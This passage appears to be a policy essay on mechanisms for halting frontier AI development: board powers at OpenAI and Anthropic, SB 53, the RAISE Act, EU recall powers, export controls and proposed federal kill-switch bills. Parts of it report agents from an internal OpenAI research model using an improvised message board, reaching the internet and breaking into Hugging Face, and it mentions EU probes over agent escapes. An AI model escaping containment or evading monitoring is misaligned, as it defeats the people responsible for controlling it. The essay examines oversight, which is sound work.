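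Licensing would make a halt easier to enforce but would not improve the measurement of whether a model had crossed a threshold. The issuer would still have to learn of the crossing, probably from tests that the developer ran, and then decide whether to renew the license. Refusing would also stop the chips' other work, including safety research and services for customers, so the issuer would hesitate to refuse on doubtful evidence.

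The choice of issuer matters just as much, because a chipmaker that refused to renew a license would hurt itself by punishing one of its best customers, much as the investor in the earlier example would lose by collecting the fine. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has opposed the idea. It argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Chips already in data centers would also keep working without a license for years.

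No leading developer appears to train its models on chips that need a renewable license. The closest system in use is Control Room, which also blocks work that lacks a current authorization, but OpenAI issues the authorizations to itself.

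## Can a board halt its own company?

The managers who control OpenAI's switch would also have to explain the lost revenue to investors. A company can instead give the power to halt to directors who don't bear the commercial cost. In the hypothetical case of the 60-day halt, managers would skip it, but a board that also counts the $900 million of expected harm to outsiders would order it.

The board needs the legal power to order a halt, and that power has to cover the right activity, since authority over releases wouldn't let it stop a dangerous training run. It also needs information that doesn't come only from the managers it may have to overrule. Its members must be hard to remove, or the owners will replace them when a halt looks likely. Employees and investors also have to comply, because engineers can resign and investors can withhold money or computing power.

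No charter can guarantee that last condition, and doubt about it can keep a board from acting at all. A halt that holds is worth $200 million to the board in the example, the difference between the $1,200 million of harm it counts and the $1,000 million cost of halting. Suppose that staff and investors might instead force the board to reverse itself, after turmoil that costs $300 million and makes nobody safer. If p is the chance that the order holds, giving it is worthwhile only when

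p × 200 > (1 − p) × 300

so p must exceed 0.6. A board that rated its chances as even would keep quiet, and outsiders would see no conflict. A halt power that nobody has used may therefore mean that no model was dangerous enough, or that the directors expected to lose.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The largest test of a board's power over a leading AI developer concerned a dismissal, not a safety halt. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

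On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs running a new research group to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

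Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as directors.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. That was a serious misjudgment, since they had the legal power to act but apparently no plan for keeping the staff.

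Later evidence suggests that the board also lacked information. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, Sutskever testified that he had thought about the problems with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Former directors also questioned his honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

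Some of the testimony did concern safety. Courthouse News reports that former directors and a former employee described raising concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, and that Toner called the nonprofit's mission "deeply related" to safety. The former employee, Rosie Campbell, had worked on safety and appeared for Musk's side, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk owns a competing AI business, so his lawyers had an incentive to choose witnesses who would make OpenAI look careless. Still, the testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model prompted the dismissal.

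A safety halt might have gone better. The directors removed a popular leader and barely explained why. A board that ordered a 60-day delay could publish the test result that prompted it and keep the chief executive in place. Employees would have less reason to quit together over a delay with an end date. No staff revolt seems to have followed OpenAI's pauses in 2026, although management, not the board, ordered them.

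But a long halt would also threaten the value of employees' shares, and a rival could offer to hire them, as Microsoft did. In 2023 the directors controlled the legal entity, but most of its value lay in people who could move to another company within days. A board that gives an unpopular order faces this problem whatever its reasons.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's next attempt at board oversight was weak at first. OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he would have had a say in whether the committee recommended overruling him.

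That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. Together with the full board, the committee gained authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

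The committee's power acquired outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have opposed the change. They agreed not to in return for commitments, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important for halts are these:

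- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

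These commitments are harder to change than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite by itself. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Ending the agreement requires both sides' written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general veto a change, but OpenAI also agreed that the committee "will continue to have" its power to order a halt, so abolishing that power would probably breach the agreement.

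The power is clearest over releases. Neither document mentions stopping a training run. But California secured an "effective approval right" for the committee over company actions relating to safety and security, and the committee's oversight extends to model development. That right might let the committee stop a training run, but the contract that defines it is not public.

Critics told CalMatters there were many ways the for-profit company could still end up in charge. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, so the body that oversees OpenAI loses money when OpenAI does. If the 60-day halt cost the company $1,000 million, the nonprofit's share would be $260 million, while its share of the $300 million the company might lose by carrying on would be only $78 million. A nonprofit that considered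 only its endowment would carry on. The rule against considering stockholders' interests is meant to prevent this, and a board that counted the $900 million of harm to outsiders would halt despite the nonprofit's stake.

The directors' other roles are a more immediate problem. Kolter is the only director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The other committee members also help run the company they oversee. OpenAI agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 but had not named one by September. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

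Even so, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. This is the only clearly documented case of a board-level body at a leading developer using its power to halt, and it became public through a rival's lawsuit.

Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay of a few days to finish tests would do OpenAI little harm, and management might have agreed to it without a committee. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the board, or because it asks only for what they can easily accept. Still, the two delays suggest that a board can routinely get small halts, which fits Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones.

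### What the committee did in 2026

The committee's power to halt releases would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Only a power over training or internal testing could have prevented the break-in.

The committee would also have had to learn of the danger in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp this, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests a few days later. Not For Private Gain adds that in late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told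 the committee, but its part-time directors were unlikely to know what the leaders handling the response did not.

A committee with its own staff might have found out sooner. The agreement with California entitles the nonprofit to reasonable support from the company, including employees and access to models, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement over how much it needs. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", though the nonprofit has the power to overrule the company on safety.

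The clearest evidence of the committee's involvement dates from after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Overseeing an inquiry is useful, but it is not the same as halting the company.

The committee's part in the other decisions of 2026 is unclear. OpenAI's posts of 1 and 3 September, on the path to Astra's release and the safety of the launch, don't mention the committee. Since company leaders are supposed to brief it on every major release, it probably reviewed Astra, and it may have asked for some of the delay. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls OpenAI's later decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra "seemingly unilateral". Jackson approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

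OpenAI could easily clear this up. It must publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain wants the first one to list each time the committee delayed a release or required a safety measure. The campaign also asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the stock market listing the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The current Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release, so an employee who read only the framework would not learn that the committee could overrule the chief executive.

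### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a less direct arrangement, in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares used mainly to elect some of the company's directors. The trust had five trustees when Anthropic described it in September 2023, none with a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so neither management nor investors can simply appoint friendlier trustees.

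Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, and its share was to rise to a majority within four years. It elected Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, a year later. A board majority chosen by the trust could order a halt or replace a chief executive who refused one, but it would risk a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

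Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic said it allowed this because the arrangement was experimental and might need correcting. AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the company had not published the size of these majorities, which made it hard to judge how secure the trust was.

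A commitment can still hold despite this kind of override if the override is difficult enough to use, as in Lohmann's model of a central banker whom the government can overrule. The difficulty depends partly on who owns the shares. If the 2023 terms still apply, gathering a supermajority from thousands of public shareholders would be slower and far more visible than persuading a few private investors. But public shareholders may care less about the mission than early backers who knew of the trust when they invested.

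The trust gained some direct powers over Anthropic's safety policy on 29 April 2026. It can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. These changes help give the trust the independent information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when it heavily redacts a report on a model at the research threshold. It also lets the trust decide on its own that a report is redacted heavily enough to require one, so management can't avoid a review just by insisting that its redactions are minor. But the reviewers' conclusions don't bind the company, and it can keep developing and selling the model during the review.

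The trust comes closest to having a veto when Anthropic's argument for a release relies largely on the dangers that rivals already pose, because both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This puts a check where the temptation is strongest, since "others would do it anyway" can justify almost any release.

The check is limited. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so that officer would probably decide whether rivals play a "major role" in the argument. Managers who wanted to avoid a vote could argue instead that the absolute risk is low. The trustees also approve reports rather than models, and Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each release, so customers might already be using a model by the time a report reached the trustees.

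In all other cases, the chief executive and the officer decide and then share the decision with the board and the trust. The trust has no general veto over releases. There is no public record of the trust refusing to approve a risk report, or of Anthropic's board ordering a halt against management's wishes. Anthropic's holds and delays in 2026 appear to have been management's decisions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

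The other large developers have no comparable body. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Internal councils of executives and researchers now review Google DeepMind's models. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above these councils. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

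Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. The company's Oversight Board has some independence, but it rules on posts and accounts on Meta's social networks and has no say over the release of AI models. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, and it now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls. None of the three companies seems to have disclosed a case in which its board halted a model.

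A controlling owner can make a halt easier, because nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk for losing a year's lead. But the halt then depends on the judgment of one person with an enormous stake in the company. Directors who ordered a halt against the owner's wishes could lose their seats at the next vote.

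## Can an outside authority impose the halt?

An outside authority such as an attorney general or the European Commission avoids the main weakness of a company board, because shareholders can't vote it out and it doesn't lose sales when a model is late. But it can do only what the law allows, which might include making a company follow its own published rules, stopping a release or recalling a model already on sale, or stopping a training run.

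| Power | Who holds it in December 2026 | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Make a company keep its own published rules | California's attorney general, since 1 January 2026. New York's will from 1 January 2027 | No publicly known penalty |
| Stop a release or recall a model | The European Commission, in the EU market, since 2 August 2026. The US Commerce Department has used export controls to similar effect | The Commission has only asked for information. The Commerce Department's order took two models offline in June 2026 |
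| Stop a training run | Nobody, under any law written for the purpose | None |

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general protects its safety committee's power to halt a release, but doesn't let the attorney general order a halt.

### Making a company follow its own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

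A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow the framework it has published. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). This gives a framework some legal force, which a voluntary policy lacks.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must adopt, publish and follow a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, the latter down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New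 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

These sums are tiny beside the cost of a halt. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the hypothetical 60-day halt, the company is $700 million better off if it carries on. California would have to prove 700 separate violations, and win the full penalty for each, for the fines alone to change the decision. Even New York's original $30 million penalty would have offset only about 4% of that gain.

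The laws probably do more to expose a breach than to punish it. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers make outsiders more likely to learn what happened. This lowers the penalty needed to make a halt believable, but nearly all of that penalty would still have to come from customers, employees and investors who cared that the company had broken the law.

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with "onerous" laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections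 from both parties, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis's point that an executive order can't block states.

Congress could override the states, but its plans have become more favorable to them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on advanced AI, to displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

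### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

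OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It cited the safety report published with the model, under which the safeguards applied only if High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged that the model lacked this autonomy.

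OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along, but it published that reading alongside the model that the broader one would have delayed. Schelling remarked that a party about to concede looks for a way to reinterpret its commitment, and this applies whether or not the party is sincere. An attorney general who brought a case would have to persuade a court that the broader reading was correct, and winning would bring a penalty OpenAI could easily afford. Ten months later, no enforcement action over the complaint has become public.

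The episode still forced OpenAI to defend its conduct against its published framework, admit that the framework was unclear, and say publicly which safeguards it thought it had to provide. The Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with if OpenAI had not published a framework, and the law gave OpenAI more reason to answer.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company with a duty to follow its own rules must follow the version in force at the time. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new text and its reasons. Astra went from first suspicion to release in 27 days. A company could therefore amend a rule, release a model that the old rule would have stopped, and only then publish the amendment, without breaking its duty to follow the framework.

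On 24 February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. This was the largest retreat so far, and the law made no visible difference to it. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but lets the company decide how strict the framework is.

Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and thezvi takes this as proof that the company will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real" if necessary. OpenAI announced its own legal compliance framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. That document doesn't mention a halt, so OpenAI could perhaps skip the halt it promises in its voluntary framework without breaching its duty under SB 53.

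Unfortunately, if the law punishes broken promises without requiring any particular promise, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less or to make its promises elsewhere. The duty still has some value, because a company that wants to ignore an inconvenient rule of its own must now either break the law or change the rule and explain why, which at least leaves a record.

The FRONTIER Act would partly fill the gap. Under the July version, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to judge whether their frameworks, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (amuse, 2026) notes that these assessments would cover risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that rewrote a threshold to avoid a halt would then risk having the assessor reject the new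 version.

### Recalling a model in Europe

The European Union has the most explicit power over models on the market. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as requirements, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. If a developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

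The Commission acquired these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers must tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it should learn of a model before release. It can then demand information and access to run its own tests. But the Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough (European Commission, 2026).

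The fines are large enough to affect a company's decision to halt. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September, according to a headline carried in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). At that turnover, the maximum would be about $2.1 billion, three times the $700 million gap in the invented case. Halting would then be cheaper if the company thought its chance of paying the fine was more than about one in three.

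But the Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, and these companies are growing fast. If that turnover was $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is not enough even if punishment is certain. The Commission also might not impose the maximum. And the fine would be for breaching the AI Act, such as by failing to reduce a systemic risk, so a developer that skipped a halt promised only in its own framework might owe nothing.

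The Commission has not yet used its power to withdraw or recall a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about the security and monitoring of advanced models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

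At that pace, formal proceedings would begin about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission has good reasons to be thorough when building a legal case, and it might move faster in an emergency. But some models are in use for less than five months, so a developer deciding whether to halt has little reason to fear a recall order the following week.

The AI Act also applies only indirectly to work inside the laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that the Act does apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute even this, arguing that the Act covers only models already on the market. On either view, the Commission would act only after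 the accident that a halt to training was supposed to prevent.

### The American export order

The US Commerce Department is the only authority known to have forced a leading model offline, and it did so with export-control law, which was written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

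The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that gave users access to Fable 5's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic said that the weaknesses it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that holding every company to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

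On 26 June the department let trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls within days. The White House had meanwhile pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that both restrictions ended through informal negotiation, and cites legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

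So a government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, but that does little to make a developer's own threat believable. The department had published no trigger beforehand, gave Anthropic few details, and set no public test that would end the restriction, so engineers could not have planned for the order and rivals could not have predicted it. The legal basis is also uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is novel to treat a model as a controlled item and to claim that giving someone access to it is an export. The order also did not forbid training, although barring foreign employees from the models could have disrupted it.

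### Who could stop a training run?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that would have regulated training. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their use was. The April version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a large new model, to be able to shut it down promptly and completely, unless the model qualified for an exemption on safety grounds. A senior executive would have had to certify compliance to a new state office every year, under penalty of perjury.

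SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown switch before training a model, like the one OpenAI's Control Room now provides for its research jobs, but the developer would normally have decided when to use it. The requirement would still have been useful, because a company that discovered a danger halfway through a training run couldn't have claimed that stopping was technically impossible.

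Members of Congress have since proposed letting federal officials order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

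Criminal penalties could deter managers whom a $1 million fine would not. But the power covers only "imminent" dangers, and Karnofsky's grey zone, in which nobody can show that a model's risk is either low or high, may last for years. During that time, a cautious official would struggle to call a danger imminent, and a company with good lawyers would insist that it was not. The power would therefore work better against a model that had already escaped than against one that had just produced a worrying test result.

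None of these bills is law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, so the bills are now more likely to pass. But Trump, who has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto them.

### The White House accord

Trump prefers promises. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

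- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

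Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nothing else binds the companies to it, and it contains no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government won't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. None of the four layers lets an outsider stop a training run or a release. An auditor that finds a serious fault can report it to the board committee, which then has to decide whether to act, with the company's money at stake.

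Outside auditors might still improve on the present arrangement, in which developers judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor could notice when a company gave itself the benefit of the doubt, but how much this would help depends on what the company lets the auditor see and whether the auditor can publish its findings. An auditor that the company hires, pays and can replace also has a conflict of interest.

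Federal review before release is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June created a way for developers to cooperate with the government on new models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the White House had shared draft standards with the companies and was considering a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed a power to block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

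### Amodei's plan for a law

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for giving government the power to stop or discourage companies from releasing a model if there is a serious risk that it will cause a catastrophe. Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 extended the idea to training. Under this plan, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block training that was too risky. According to Common Dreams, independent testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

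Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) makes the most specific proposal, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research. A legal waiting period would work like a tripwire controlled by an outsider, since it would start automatically and the agency would have to act only to extend it.

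A company would also lose much less by halting if a law made its American rivals halt too, so it would have much less reason to resist. And unlike a private agreement to delay products, a legal requirement would not expose the companies to a charge of acting as a cartel.

Amodei's outline leaves open which models are powerful enough to trigger the wait and what evidence would justify blocking a training run that hasn't started. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the government would have to rely on forecasts, earlier models and the company's security. Thezvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but can't see how to write a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. Companies can complete an assessment without taking it seriously, just as they can with a framework.

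### OpenAI's plan for shared limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay called "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

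OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word in a passage of N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. One that gives each a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, so a lower figure means better prediction. (In practice models predict fragments of words, and comparisons have to allow for different ways of dividing the text.)

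A perplexity score is a much clearer trigger than "a superhuman research scientist", because any two people using the same model and passage would calculate the same number. But the model must never have seen the passage, or the score will partly measure memory. OpenAI had the same worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure danger, since further training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary prose. OpenAI accepts that perplexity would need to be used with other tests.

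The proposal responds to a weakness of voluntary halts. OpenAI met this weakness in September, when it paused without knowing what its rivals were doing. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, which would help rivals check the first half of the bargain.

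Altman calls the plan a "high-level idea", and its central detail still seems undecided, namely who would stop a company that passed a limit without permission. If the developers do it, the plan depends on each trusting the others to give up a lead. Amodei's version gives that job to a government.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known critic of such plans is David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

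Sacks also thinks the companies don't need a law to slow down. In September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that lawsuits over dangerous products already give them a reason to be careful, and that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail.

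He was right that they didn't need permission. OpenAI paused most of its training of top models later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But those halts lasted days or weeks. A longer one would test whether the two really are a duopoly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so if OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped for those weeks, their customers could have switched to Google.

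Liability can't replace a halt power either. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its assets, so its managers will tend to give too little weight to the risk of one. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation, so that complying with an AI law would not protect a company from being sued. That answers Sacks's complaint that the companies want an approval process to replace product liability.

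The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Amuse cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act, and fears that if only three firms qualify as assessors, the shortage will effectively ban new developers. Sacks says that METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, and Karnofsky has conceded that impartial reviewers are scarce. If incumbents help write the rules and their acquaintances do the inspections, the rules could easily protect the incumbents from competition and embarrassment.

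Yet the bills are poorly suited to crushing small rivals. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would examine only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. It also has rules on assessors' conflicts of interest and requires an annual study of whether there are enough assessors. Trump has raised almost the opposite objection, that the regulation the companies are asking for could drive them into bankruptcy. Each objection could be right about a different rule, but the same rule couldn't both protect the incumbents and ruin them.

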